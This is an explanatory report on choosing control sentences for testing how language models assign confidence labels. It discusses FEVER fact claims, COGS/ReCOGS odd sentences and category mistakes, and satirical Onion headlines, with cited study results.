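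Newer collections may have the same weakness. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared nine systems on four sets of claims other than FEVER. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the most accurate system was a small model they had trained on the claims alone. It reached 61.8%, ahead of much larger language models that received evidence. They suspect that the wording of the claims reveals the labels, so evaluators who replace FEVER with a newer set still need to check for such cues.

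### Wrong labels

Thorne and colleagues checked 227 claims themselves and found the wrong label on 4 (1.8%). With numbers this small, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 4.5%. Another 3% of the claims had faults in the writing that nobody had flagged.

Labeling errors at this rate barely affect the true-false gap. If 2 of 100 "false" claims are true and a model rates those two "very high", its average rating for false claims rises by 0.06, which would not change the conclusion about any of the 2023 models.

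Labelling errors matter more when an evaluator counts individual failures. A model that gives "very high" to 2 of 100 claims labelled false may have made no mistake, so someone should read those claims before calling the model unreliable. Checking all 200 claims by hand would take seven to ten hours at the pace FEVER's annotators worked, and would also catch the outdated facts and weak refutations.

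### Whether models have seen the answers

Contamination is the presence of test sentences, or their labels, in a model's training data. Learning the facts behind the sentences is different from learning the labels. Most language models learn from Wikipedia, and the control relies on this because it tests whether a model can use facts it should know. A model that gives "LinkedIn is based in Russia" a low rating because it has read about LinkedIn passes fairly.

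If a model has learned during training that particular FEVER sentences go with the label "refuted", it could show a large true-false gap on FEVER without judging the content of any sentence. That gap would give no reason to expect a similar one on climate statements. Training on FEVER would also teach a model that "not" and "only" usually signal a false claim, so contamination could make these surface cues more harmful.

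FEVER's claims and most of their labels have been online since 2018, and developers of some tools have trained on them. For *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) chose a version of an encoder whose training data leaves out FEVER. The standard version presumably includes it. An encoder is a model that helps a search system find relevant passages. It doesn't decide whether a claim is true, so training one on FEVER is not evidence that chatbots have learned the labels.

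How much fact-checking collections overlap with language models' pretraining data is largely unknown. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and describe the overlap as unknown, even though anyone can download both models' weights.

Labelled claims are most likely to appear in the data for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example tasks with their answers, because a fact-checking claim and its label already have that form. If a developer publishes this data, an evaluator can search it for the control claims. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that the model may have seen FEVER and to include some new claims for comparison. A much larger gap on the FEVER claims than on new claims of similar difficulty would suggest that the model had memorised labels.

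### How recent models do on FEVER claims

Thibault and colleagues ran the test closest to the control task, using GPT-4 on FEVER with and without web search. Its F1 score, which combines the share of each type of claim that a model finds with the share it gets right when it names that type, was 89.2% without search and 88.6% with it. Search did not help, which suggests that GPT-4 had already learned most of the facts, though memorised labels would produce the same result. On LIAR, a set of political statements, its score without search was only 50.7%.

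More recent studies mostly give the model evidence and ask whether the evidence supports the claim. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) supplied evidence with each of FEVER's 9,999 test claims. Chen and Li used 2,000 claims, with passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. Pavlíček and colleagues used 100 claims and searched just 46 passages that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence. All three studies used FEVER's three labels, so random guessing would score about 33%.

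| Study | Model | What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamta and Cocarascu | Llama 3 8B | Claim and evidence | 57.4% |
| Mamta and Cocarascu | Mistral 7B | Claim and evidence | 72.7% |
| Mamta and Cocarascu | BERT, trained on FEVER | Claim and evidence | 94.0% |
| Chen and Li | Qwen3-8B | Claim and search results | 57–60% |
| Chen and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | Claim and search results | 48–53% |
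| Pavlíček and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 9B | Claim and search results from a tiny collection | 81% |

Mamta and Cocarascu also report 77.4% for Gemma 7B, but this figure is uncertain because their breakdown by claim type gives much lower scores for the same condition.

Comparing these scores with GPT-4's, which look better, is misleading. All the models except BERT have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading systems. BERT is older and even smaller, and the researchers had trained it for the task. The models also had to recognise when the evidence was insufficient, which a test with only true and false claims does not require.

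The wording of a prompt can prevent a test from measuring a model's knowledge. Chen and Li removed the evidence from 64 FEVER claims but kept a prompt that asked for answers based on evidence, and Qwen3-8B answered "not enough information" every time. They point out that this is a reasonable way to follow the prompt and doesn't show whether the model could tell true claims from false ones. Using the same prompt for a control set would show no gap between true and false claims, even for a model that could label every claim correctly under a different prompt.

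A model can also reason correctly and still give the wrong label. Qwen 3.5 9B wrote that the evidence refuted the Labor Day claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same 293 requests twice, with settings meant to make the answers repeatable, and 20 verdicts changed. Five of the 100 FEVER claims went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a difference of a few claims between two models may mean little.

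### Small changes to the wording

Mamta and Cocarascu tested whether models could still judge a claim after small changes to its words or letters. They applied 16 kinds of change to the claims and did not change the evidence. The table shows how accuracy fell for four of these kinds.

| Change to the claim | Example | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | LinkedIn is based in Russia. | 57.4% | 72.7% | 94.0% |
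| Replacing adjectives with synonyms | "good" becomes "nice" | 46.8% | 69.7% | 81.4% |
| Swapping neighbouring letters | Liknedin is based in russia. | 39.1% | 65.7% | 71.9% |
| Shuffling the words | Oscar Isaac not did act in X-Men | 35.7% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Replacing half the letters with lookalikes | "Scandal" becomes "5candal" | 37.5% | 46.6% | 48.7% |

Training on FEVER gave BERT the best score on the original claims, but not on all the altered ones. On claims with lookalike characters, its score fell by 45 points and was barely above Mistral's. High accuracy on FEVER's original claims can therefore depend heavily on their exact form, which is another reason to test a model on claims it cannot have seen.

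Some of the decline comes from flaws in the altered claims rather than from the models. In one example, swapping characters turned 1997 into 1979, which made a true claim about the release date of *No Way Out* false. The researchers kept the label "supported" and counted "refuted" as an error. Replacing "good" with "nice" also changed the title of the film *A Good Day to Die Hard*. Anyone who alters control claims to get around memorised labels has to check that the original label is still correct for each new sentence.

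For a control set, light changes such as a rephrased verb are more useful than scrambled letters. Climate statements from published reports contain few spelling mistakes, so a model's trouble with "Liknedin" is weak evidence of how it handled those statements.

### An easy test and its alternatives

FEVER's true and false claims may be too easy to show differences between current models. GPT-4 already scored close to 90% from memory in 2024, and leading models have improved much since then. This is an inference, because none of the studies above tests a 2026 frontier model on FEVER from memory. If one model labelled 98% of 200 claims correctly and another 96%, the 2-point difference would be within the margin of error of about 3 percentage points and smaller than the share of claims with wrong labels or faulty wording.

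This is not a serious defect in a positive control. The claims only have to detect a model, a prompt or a scoring program that fails badly, as Command-XL did. If every model passes, the control has worked, but it cannot rank the models or show which of them has a mild tendency to answer "high".

Harder claims could reveal such a tendency, because it can affect more answers when the model is unsure. GPT-4 scored only about 62% from memory on each of FEVEROUS and HoVer, two related collections that also passed Thibault and colleagues' checks for cue words and clarity. But a wrong answer to a hard claim may just reflect a missing fact, which is the uncertainty the control was meant to avoid. Evaluators can keep the easy claims as the control and report results on the harder ones separately.

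AVeriTeC contains claims that people actually made rather than ones written by annotators, but its labels are unbalanced. In the sample of 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 were labelled "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, one point more than their model did. A control set drawn from AVeriTeC should contain equal numbers of true and false claims.

Evaluators can also use claims written after the model's training ended, which it cannot have memorised. These claims should be about facts from before that date. Newer facts would not be in the training data, so a failure to separate true from false would not show how the model uses the labels.

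The new sentences can also come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The Danube flows into the Black Sea" and "The Danube flows into the Baltic Sea." Neither sentence contains a negation, so a model can't tell them apart by reacting to words like "not." With enough pairs, and with each place name appearing in both true and false sentences, a large true-false gap would be hard to explain without knowledge of the facts. Writing and checking 100 such pairs takes longer than downloading FEVER, and they stay useful only if the evaluator keeps them offline.

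## Meaningless sentences and sentences that cannot be verified

Lacombe and colleagues describe their 100 ReCOGS sentences as both "nonsensical" and "unverifiable", but these are separate faults. "Every pie knows Eva" is nonsense, or close to it, because pies don't know anyone. "Mia ate a cake" makes sense, but nobody can check it without knowing which Mia the writer meant. Most of the sentences in ReCOGS resemble the one about Mia, so a model's refusal to label them is different evidence from a refusal to label nonsense.

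### Four kinds of "nonsense"

In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) divide strange sentences into two groups. An anomalous sentence is odd but could make sense in the right situation. For example, "The building bounced through the party" could describe someone dressed as a building at a costume party. Pure nonsense, such as their example "settling dog transparent", allows no interpretation.

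An evaluator needs a finer division, because the reason a sentence fails determines the answer a model should give.

| Kind | Example | What is wrong | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category mistake | Every pie knows Eva. | The verb applies to the wrong kind of thing. | "Low" or no label, depending on a philosophical dispute |
| Invented words | The snerf plimmed a dovit. | The grammar is clear, but the words have no meaning. | No label |
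| Random word string | settling dog transparent | The words don't form a statement. | No label |
| Unverifiable sentence | Mia ate a cake. | Nothing identifies the person or the event. | No label, or "low" if that means a lack of evidence |

"I don't know" is an accurate answer to the sentence with invented words, because English has many rare technical terms and a model can't reliably rule out that "plimmed" is one of them. A random string makes no claim, so "I don't know" suits it less well, but it is the closest reply the climate prompt allows. "Low" is a poor answer to a string because it expresses a degree of confidence in a claim.

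A sentence can also be clear but describe something impossible. Anyone can picture the event in "A plane entered a car" and judge it impossible, so the expected response is "low", as for any false claim. The line between impossible and meaningless sentences is not sharp, since some linguists, including Márta Abrusán, whom Olsen and Padó cite, count statements that could never be true as a form of nonsense.

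### How COGS generates its sentences

ReCOGS is a revision of an earlier dataset called COGS. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wanted to test whether a model can work out what a new sentence means from familiar parts, as a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The model reads a sentence and has to produce its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "Mia ate a cake", the formula is:

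eat.agent(x₁, Mia) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃) AND cake(x₃)

Here x₁ is the eating event and x₃ is the thing eaten. The numbers are the positions of "ate" and "cake" in the sentence, counting from zero. In words, there was an eating, Mia did it, and the thing eaten was a cake. The task doesn't depend on whether this happened, so COGS has no truth labels.

Kim and Linzen generated the sentences with a set of grammatical rules. A program picks a sentence pattern, such as an active sentence with an object or a passive one without "by". Most patterns have about a 5% chance of being picked, and those that place one statement inside another ("Emma said that...") have about an 8% chance. The program then fills the gaps from lists of 403 common nouns, 100 first names and 113 verbs. The nouns came from a standard inventory of young children's vocabulary and a large collection of British English, and the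 names from the most popular American baby names of 2019.

Words further down each list are less likely to be selected, so the second word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often as the first. A few words, including "Emma" and "cake", therefore appear very often.

Kim and Linzen's simple rules restrict which words go together only by animacy, meaning whether a noun refers to a living being. For example, only a person or an animal can smile or sleep. Kim and Linzen point out that real verbs are much more restrictive. We expect what someone eats to be edible, but their rules allow Emma to eat a ring. They acknowledge that some of the sentences are odd as a result, but they did not set out to write nonsense.

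The animacy rule also removes many of the clearest category mistakes. COGS doesn't allow a pie to be the subject of "know", though it can be the object of "respect". The sentence "Every pie knows Eva" comes from a different collection, in which lifeless things were deliberately given human actions.

Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) found that models' scores on COGS depended heavily on details irrelevant to meaning. For example, deleting redundant symbols from the formulas raised some scores considerably. So in *ReCOGS* they rewrote the formulas and kept the sentences largely unchanged. Potts also advised Lacombe and colleagues on their climate study, which may be why they used the dataset.

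Wu and colleagues changed a few sentences. They added 15,360 training examples, about 11% of the new training set, by joining existing ones. They also moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted filler words, which produced sentences such as "The box in the tent Emma was um um lended." That sentence is hard to read, but it still has a meaning, and the dataset supplies a formula for it.

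### How many of the sentences are odd

A copy of COGS on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, opens with 99 sentences and one single word, "touch". A second batch of rows on Hugging Face adds 100 more sentences. Sorting the 199 by hand gives roughly these shares:

| Type of sentence | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary event | The child talked. Emma passed a cake to the girl. | About 60% |
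| A strange or impossible event with a clear meaning | The dog sold the girl a cake. A cat disintegrated a girl. | About a third |
| A verb applied to the wrong kind of thing | The crayon was nursed. The champion helped the donut. | 5–7% |

The last row covers between 9 and 14 sentences, depending on how strictly one judges them. Nobody can nurse a crayon, but "The block was tolerated by Samuel" could describe a man who puts up with an ugly block of flats. Allowing for sample size as well, the true share in COGS could be from about 2% to 12%. The boundary between ordinary and strange sentences is even more subjective, and another reader might move ten or twenty sentences across it.

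Many of the strange sentences would suit a children's story. Turtles post roses and frogs sell knives. Elsewhere in the copy on Hugging Face, a horse grows a yogurt. These sentences are funny because a reader understands them immediately.

Lacombe and colleagues describe their 100 sentences as "nonsensical but grammatically correct" and don't explain how they picked them. If they searched for the oddest ones, their set could have a much higher proportion of category mistakes than the dataset as a whole. If they picked at random, the set probably contained about six category mistakes and roughly 60 ordinary sentences, and the remaining third were strange but clear.

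If the sentences were drawn at random, too few of them were meaningless to account for most of the published no-answer rates of 57% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 25% for GPT-4. GPT-3.5-turbo's 57 refusals would outnumber the strange and meaningless sentences combined, so some must have been for sentences that describe ordinary events, most likely because the model could not check them.

COGS and ReCOGS each have training, development, test and generalization sets, and it also matters which set the sentences are drawn from. According to the COGS GitHub page, the development and test sets follow the same patterns as the training data, while the generalization set contains the new combinations that models have to interpret. Of the generalization set's 21,000 sentences, 2,000 nest phrases or clauses 3 to 12 levels deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced." A model may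 decline to label such a sentence simply because it is long and tangled.

The sentences also reuse the same few people and objects, and 38 of the 199 mention a cake. They give less independent evidence than sentences about different subjects would, so the usual margin of error understates the uncertainty in the no-answer rates.

The COGS sentences are published, but this is less of a problem than it is for FEVER. A model that had memorised COGS would have learned a formula for each sentence, and the formulas would not help it choose a confidence label.

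### When nobody can check the sentence

"I don't know" is the right reply to "Mia ate a cake" because the sentence doesn't give enough information to investigate it, although a person who was in the room with Mia could answer. The reply reflects the limits of what the model can find out, so it would be a mistake to count it as a sign that the model had detected nonsense.

"Low" is also defensible if it means that the evidence is thin, as in the IPCC's usage. But if a model uses "low" to mean "false", the label amounts to a claim that Mia didn't eat one, which the evidence supports no better than the claim that she did. Whether the label is correct depends on which meaning the model used, and the label alone doesn't show that.

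Some COGS sentences are true when read literally. In the COGS formulas, "a girl" means that the rest of the sentence holds for at least one girl. "A girl snored" therefore requires only that some girl has snored at some time, which nobody would dispute. "A penny rolled" and "A strawberry burned" are true for the same reason. A model that answers "very high" to these sentences may be reading them as the dataset's makers intended, even though its answer is over-confident when judged against the expected response.

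In conversation, people usually take "A girl snored" to be about a particular girl on a particular night, which makes it unverifiable again. A model has no conversation to help it interpret the sentence. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using only sentences with a first name or "the", such as "The captain ate", where the reader has to know which captain is meant.

A model might also give "The captain ate" a high label because captains do eat. Plausibility is the wrong basis for a confidence label, since the prompt defines confidence by how strongly evidence and agreement support the statement. An evaluator can test for this by comparing ordinary unverifiable sentences with strange ones. If "The captain ate" gets "high" and "The dog sold the girl a cake" gets "low", the labels probably reflect how plausible each event is.

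The wording of the control prompt adds some pressure to answer, because it states that humans have already evaluated the statement and asks what level they chose. This is roughly true of the FEVER claims, which annotators did judge, but nobody assessed the evidence that Mia ate a cake. To decline, a model has to reject the premise that a rating exists, or at least answer that it can't guess the rating.

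### Are category mistakes false?

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with a sentence like "Every pie knows Eva", so an evaluator who includes one has to choose a view or accept more than one answer.

On one view, "The pie knows Eva" is false because pies don't know anything. Category mistakes then differ from other false sentences only in how obviously false they are, and "low" is the only correct label. The main difficulty is that denying a category mistake often sounds nearly as odd as asserting it. If "The pie knows Eva" were an ordinary falsehood, "The pie doesn't know Eva" should be an ordinary truth, yet people hearing it would wonder what the speaker was talking about. Defenders can reply that plenty of true sentences sound odd because nobody would have a reason to say them.

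Another view is that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless. This explains why a category mistake and its denial both sound wrong. But each word in "Every pie knows Eva" has a meaning, and the words combine as they do in "Every teacher knows Eva". Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and the same principle seems to apply here. COGS depends on that principle, and gives "The crayon was nursed" a formula of the same form as the one for "The donut was thrown".

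The remaining possibility is that the sentence has a meaning but is neither true nor false. Someone who asks whether the pie knows Eva assumes that pies can know people. They can't, so on this view neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. The philosopher Ofra Magidor argues in *Category Mistakes* (2013) that such sentences are meaningful, and that they sound odd because they rest on a false assumption of this kind. Her explanation doesn't require that they lack a truth value, because one can hold that a sentence with a false assumption is false.

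The three views lead to different expected responses, and related questions make the differences clearer. The question in the last column is whether any pie knows Eva in a story where every pie knows her.

| View | "Every pie knows Eva." | "No pie knows Eva." | Does any pie in the story know Eva? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | "Low" | "Very high" | Yes |
| Meaningless | No label | No label | No answer possible |
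| Meaningful, but neither true nor false | No label | No label | Yes |

Lacombe and colleagues accept both "low" and no label, which keeps them neutral on the philosophical question. This is fair, since it would be strange to fail a model for an answer that only some philosophers accept. However, a model that gives "low" to everything passes just as one that recognises a category mistake does.

The only alternative to a label in their prompt is "I don't know", which is an awkward reply on all three views. If the sentence is false, a careful model can label it correctly. If it is meaningless, there is nothing to know, and if it lacks a truth value, the model can identify that too. The reply fits "Mia ate a cake" much better. An evaluator who wants to study category mistakes could offer a separate reply, such as "This statement doesn't make sense."

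### How people rate anomalous sentences

Deliberately odd sentences make more sense than their makers supposed. Olsen and Padó took 40 sentences at random from each of five collections that researchers use as examples of impossible or unacceptable English. Sixteen people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense").

| Collection | How its makers produced the odd sentences | Example |
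|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | Added an adjective that makes the statement impossible | Dead ice is melted. |
| BLiMP | Gave human actions to lifeless things | Tina is fired by the radius. |
| PAP | Combined subjects, verbs and objects that don't fit | The moon revolves the album. |
| CConS | Reversed the usual sizes of two things | A chicken lived in a bird's beak. |
| Cusp | Altered the words of metaphors | The date was a bus. |

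Each sentence received four ratings without any context. The raters then read a short context written by a language model and rated the sentence again. The context came from Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini for two of these ratings and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for the other two. Both are small models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The sentences averaged about 3.9 without a context, close to the middle of the scale. The average rose to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and 5.38 with Llama's. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" went from 1 to 6 when Llama described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run. Neither model wrote a context that made sense of "The posterity conducts the origin."

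Ratings differed widely between the collections. BLiMP came closest to real nonsense, and its most common rating was 1. Both raters gave the maximum of 7 to 36% of the ADEPT sentences, including "An entangled mammal plays", which is unusual but not meaningless. A control set drawn from ADEPT would therefore contain many sentences that people find perfectly sensible.

The results favour the view that category mistakes are meaningful. A story about enchanted cakes can make "Some cake was talking about Brian" acceptable without redefining any of the words, which is hard to explain if the sentence had no meaning. The evidence is weaker where the context turned the sentence into a metaphor, because the words may then have taken on a new meaning.

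The raters often disagreed. Kendall's tau-b, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of items, was only 0.164, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Averages over hundreds of ratings are still informative, but one person's rating of a single sentence is not. Anyone who selects control sentences by their ratings needs considerably more than two raters per sentence.

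The design may also have raised the ratings. The raters alternated between bare sentences and sentences with a context, and for every bare sentence they judged how easily they could think of a situation where it would make sense. After a few rounds, they probably began to imagine such situations for themselves.

#### The 45.5% figure

Olsen and Padó report that only 45.5% of the sentences counted as "purely nonsensical" without a context, and 24.5% with one. They don't define the phrase, but these percentages can't be the shares of ratings equal to 1, the lowest score, because those shares are much smaller. They describe the ratings of sentences without a context as spread almost evenly over the seven scores, which would make about 14% of them 1s. With a context, raters gave a 1 in 56 of about 800 ratings, or 7%.

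The figures could be the shares of sentences that received a 1 from at least one of their four raters, which would be 91 of the 200 sentences without a context and 49 with a context. This is consistent with the 56 ratings of 1, which could easily be spread over 49 sentences. The figures could also be the shares of ratings below the midpoint of 4. Three of the seven scores are below 4, so an even spread of ratings would put about 43% there.

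Neither reading means that nearly half the sentences are pure nonsense. If the first reading is right, more than half the sentences never received the lowest score, and many of the others probably received it from only one person. The 45.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many sentences from these collections belong in a control set.

### Models that find meaning where there is none

Olsen and Padó also asked the two models to rate the sentences. Both were much stricter than the human raters. Llama's most common rating for a bare sentence was 1 and Phi's was 2. These models evidently don't treat every grammatical sentence as sensible, which is encouraging for using nonsense as a negative control. But neither model ever declined to score a bare sentence. A model can also rate a sentence as senseless and still label it "high" when asked about confidence.

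When Phi rated sentences alongside the contexts it had written for them, it gave them all nearly the same score, regardless of how sensible it had rated them without a context. It also gave the maximum score 18 times as often as Llama did. Phi may have been responding more to the presence of an explanation than to its quality.

The contexts show how readily a model will invent support for an empty phrase. When asked for a situation in which "Small bush wins no more" makes sense, one model described it as a common poker saying that warns players against holding on to weak hands. Olsen and Padó found no trace of the expression online. They counted 24 contexts that appealed to special jargon, 20 of them from Llama, and found no online examples of many of the supposed usages. The models were instructed to find a meaning, so the result doesn't show that they would do this unprompted. But it suggests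 that a control prompt may elicit invented support if it implies that the sentence has been studied or rated.

Some sentences sound meaningful because of their style. "Stillness unfolds the boundless pattern of truth," for example, sounds wise but has no evident content. Eugenio Herrera-Berg and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), asked GPT-4 and other models to rate how profound such statements were, along with mundane and motivational ones. The models' ratings correlated with people's, but nearly all the models rated the empty statements as more profound than people did. Including examples in the prompt brought the models' ratings closer to people's, but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not.

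The study concerns profoundness rather than confidence, and its models are now old, but it still points to a gap in the climate control set. The meaningless sentences in that set are all plain statements about cakes and giraffes. A model that responds to a learned or authoritative tone would do well on those and could still label solemn nonsense "high". Climate reports are written in an authoritative tone, so it would be useful to add a few sentences that sound impressive but mean nothing.

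A model can also mistake a meaningful sentence for nonsense. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on what they call "nonsense with depth", remarks that look absurd but make a point. A model that dismissed every odd sentence would pass the usual nonsense check but fail this test. Olsen and Padó cite this study as evidence that models write more fluently than they understand.

Questions are a harder test than statements, because a model has to build on a mistake to answer a nonsensical question. Shi Feng and colleagues (2018) removed words from questions until people couldn't understand what remained, and the models of the time often kept giving their original answers with high confidence. Ashim Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that models of the BERT family also gave confident labels to scrambled text, though they learned to recognise it when trained on invalid examples. Those systems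 had to choose an answer, but a current chatbot can say that a question makes no sense, so we learn more about it when it fails to object.

### Separating nonsense from missing information

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about how a model handles category mistakes from a set of a hundred sentences that includes only about six of them. If the model declined three of the six, the true rate at which it declines them could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A set meant to test several kinds of nonsense needs a separate group of sentences for each kind, with a separate result. Around 100 sentences per group would reduce the margin of error to 10 percentage points or less.

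Matched pairs would show more directly what a model is responding to. "The girl was nursed" and "The crayon was nursed" have the same grammar, and neither identifies its subject, so both are equally hard to check. A model that declines both at the same rate is probably responding to the missing information. If it declines the crayon sentence more often, or rates it lower, it is also responding to the fact that crayons are not nursed. COGS makes such pairs easy to produce because its rules already place people and objects in the same position, so the evaluator only has to swap the noun.

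## Satirical news

Satirical headlines usually name real people and places, read like ordinary journalism and start from a real event. The invented part may be only a few words long, but it makes the sentence false. Most of FEVER's false claims are simpler, because they get one plain fact wrong.

### One headline taken apart

In January 2023, The Onion published the headline "Trump Returns To Facebook After 2 Years To Find Everyone Engaged And Having Babies". Around the same time, it ran a short item on the real news behind the joke. Meta had announced that it would restore Donald Trump's Facebook and Instagram accounts two years after suspending him over posts about the Capitol riot.

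| Part of the message | Status |
|---|---|
| Trump had been off Facebook for two years. | True |
| He returned. | Premature, because Meta had only announced that it would restore the account, but true later |
| He found everyone engaged and having babies. | Invented, and false if taken literally |
| People who leave a social network often find on their return that their friends have settled down. | Implied, and probably true |
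| Trump used Facebook like anyone else, to keep up with old friends. | Implied as a joke |

If we treat the headline as a factual claim, the right label is "low", because one false part makes the whole claim false. But a model that answers "high" may have recognised the news about Trump's account and ignored the rest. That mistake is different from accepting that Lisbon is the capital of Norway, and it may be more informative about the climate test, since a climate statement can combine several findings in one sentence.

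*Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted Despite Making Serious Advances"* (West and Horvitz, 2019) compares satirical headlines with nearly identical serious ones to study how the satire works. For example, "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" becomes believable when "Bob Dylan" replaces "God". West and Horvitz call the usual mechanism a false analogy. In this example, God and Bob Dylan are both unpredictable, but only a person can receive a diagnosis.

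Of the pairs analysed, 64% contrasted something possible with something impossible, 28% contrasted something normal with something abnormal, and only 8% contrasted something that happened with something that did not. A model can therefore reject most of these satirical headlines without knowing the news, much as it can reject "A plane entered a car". The 8% are a harder test because nothing about the event itself shows that the headline is satire.

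### What the Onion collection contains

Lacombe and colleagues took their 37 sentences from *Onion_News*, a collection of about 33,900 rows that the Hugging Face user Biddls published. Each row holds a headline and the article text, separated by a marker, though some rows lack one or the other. No row is labeled as true or false.

Not everything in the collection is satire. A hand count of the first 100 rows on Hugging Face gives three kinds of item:

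| Kind of item | Rows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented news report | 65 | Man Has Watched All 761 Movies |
| Real news | 18 | Tim Cook Takes 40% Pay Cut |
| List, guide or other feature | 17 | Things To Never Google After You Commit A Crime |

All the real news items except the one about Pizza Hut's record-breaking pizza end with the question "What do you think?" On The Onion's website, joke replies from invented members of the public follow the question. The collection omits these replies, leaving only a short, accurate news summary.

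The first 100 rows come from a few weeks around January 2023, and the mix may differ elsewhere in the collection. If 18% of all rows were real news, a random draw of 37 headlines would include about seven true ones. Lacombe and colleagues do not explain how they chose their sentences, so their set could contain more or fewer than that.

Even the invented reports contain facts. "'No Way To Prevent This,' Says Only Nation Where This Regularly Happens" appears twice in the 100 rows, once for each of two real mass shootings in California. The two articles are almost identical except for the place, the number of victims and the residents they quote. An evaluator who samples rows at random should remove such repeats.

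#### Headlines and sentences from the article

An evaluator can use the headline or a sentence from the article. Headlines work better without the rest of the article because The Onion's writers start with them. West and Horvitz explain that the writers produce about 600 headlines a week, accept 16, and write an article only if the headline is funny by itself.

A sentence taken out of a satirical article often loses the joke. One report describes paediatric guidelines that advise children with obesity to "compensate with personality". It also includes the claim that more than 14 million children in the United States have obesity, which is close to official estimates from the time, so that sentence is true on its own. In another, a man sends a slice of ham to a woman across a deli, and the deli worker tells her that he left his number. Nobody could check that sentence without the rest of the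 story, so it belongs with sentences like "Mia ate a cake".

### Three defensible answers

The expected response to satire is the least settled of the four sentence types because it depends on how the model interprets the sentence and whether the sentence is true. "Low" is right if the model treats an invented report as a factual claim. If the model treats the report as fiction, no label applies, since there is no evidence to weigh about a made-up event. If the sentence happens to be true, "high" or "very high" is right.

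Lacombe and colleagues allow for all three. Without a label for each sentence, "medium" is the only answer that is always wrong. "I don't know" is an awkward reply to a joke, as it is to a category mistake. An evaluator could add "This is satire" as an option, but would then have to offer it for every type of sentence, including the climate statements, to keep the prompts comparable.

Individual truth labels would make the test much stricter. Suppose that 7 of the 37 sentences are true and 30 are invented, and that two models answer as follows:

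| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 true sentences | All "high" | All "low" |
| 30 invented sentences | All "low" | 7 "high", 23 "low" |
| Average score on all 37 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Average on true minus average on invented | 2.00 | −0.47 |

Model A makes no mistakes, while Model B gets every true sentence wrong and accepts seven invented ones as true, yet both have the same average over the whole set. Lacombe and colleagues report only such averages for satire, so their results could not distinguish the two models.

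Labelling 37 sentences would take less than two hours at the pace FEVER's annotators worked. An annotator would mark each sentence as true, invented or impossible to check, and note the date for facts that may change. A compound headline like the one about Trump should count as invented if any essential part of it is invented.

Evaluators who use larger collections still have to decide which sentences are true. The University of Washington's *Fact Checking* project offers 14,170 Onion articles labelled "satire", but the label describes the publication, not the truth of each article. Golbeck, Shetye and colleagues (2018) coded and verified their stories by hand to separate satire from fake news, which people write to deceive. That distinction depends on the writer's intention, so it doesn't establish which sentences are true.

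### How well people and models spot satire

People misjudge satirical headlines too. West and Horvitz asked players of an online game to estimate how likely a headline was to have come from a serious outlet. The table covers headlines with at least two ratings, and most of these headlines had exactly two.

| Players' judgement | Satirical headlines | Serious headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Most called it satirical | 65% | 10% |
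| Evenly divided | 27% | 33% |
| Most called it serious | 8% | 57% |

If every headline had received exactly two ratings, about 78% of the ratings of satirical headlines and 74% of the ratings of serious ones would be correct. Players believed the satirical headline "Baltimore looking for safer city to host Super Bowl parade" and doubted a real report that the beer brand Schlitz was returning. A knowledgeable and careful model may therefore misjudge some items when it sees only their headlines.

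Recent results for models are mixed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) tests whether models can detect satire in sentences that mix languages. The table gives their accuracy with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and after training on labelled examples.

| Model | Instructions only | Step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
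| Gemma 4 31B | 62.4% | 63.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 58.2% | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| RoLlama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 47.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 43.0% | 67.7% |
| RoMistral 7B | 35.0% | 44.2% | 73.0% |

Gemma 4 did much better than Gemma 3 at a similar size, so newer models may have improved at this. Reasoning step by step made little difference to the strongest model. Training helped all six models that received it and brought RoMistral from last place to within a point of Gemma 4 31B. A gain that large suggests that the models learned regularities specific to this material, possibly stylistic ones, so they may not be as accurate on Onion headlines. Mixed-language sentences are probably harder than plain English, and none of these models is among today's strongest.

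Models have particular trouble with subtle satire. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) tests how well models rate the level of satire in artificial comments that joke about fabricated claims. Seven older BERT-type models chose the right level for only 37% to 42% of comments. In one error, a model chose "low" for a remark that nudity seemed to be "the new immunity booster", which was labelled "high satire", perhaps because the joke is indirect.

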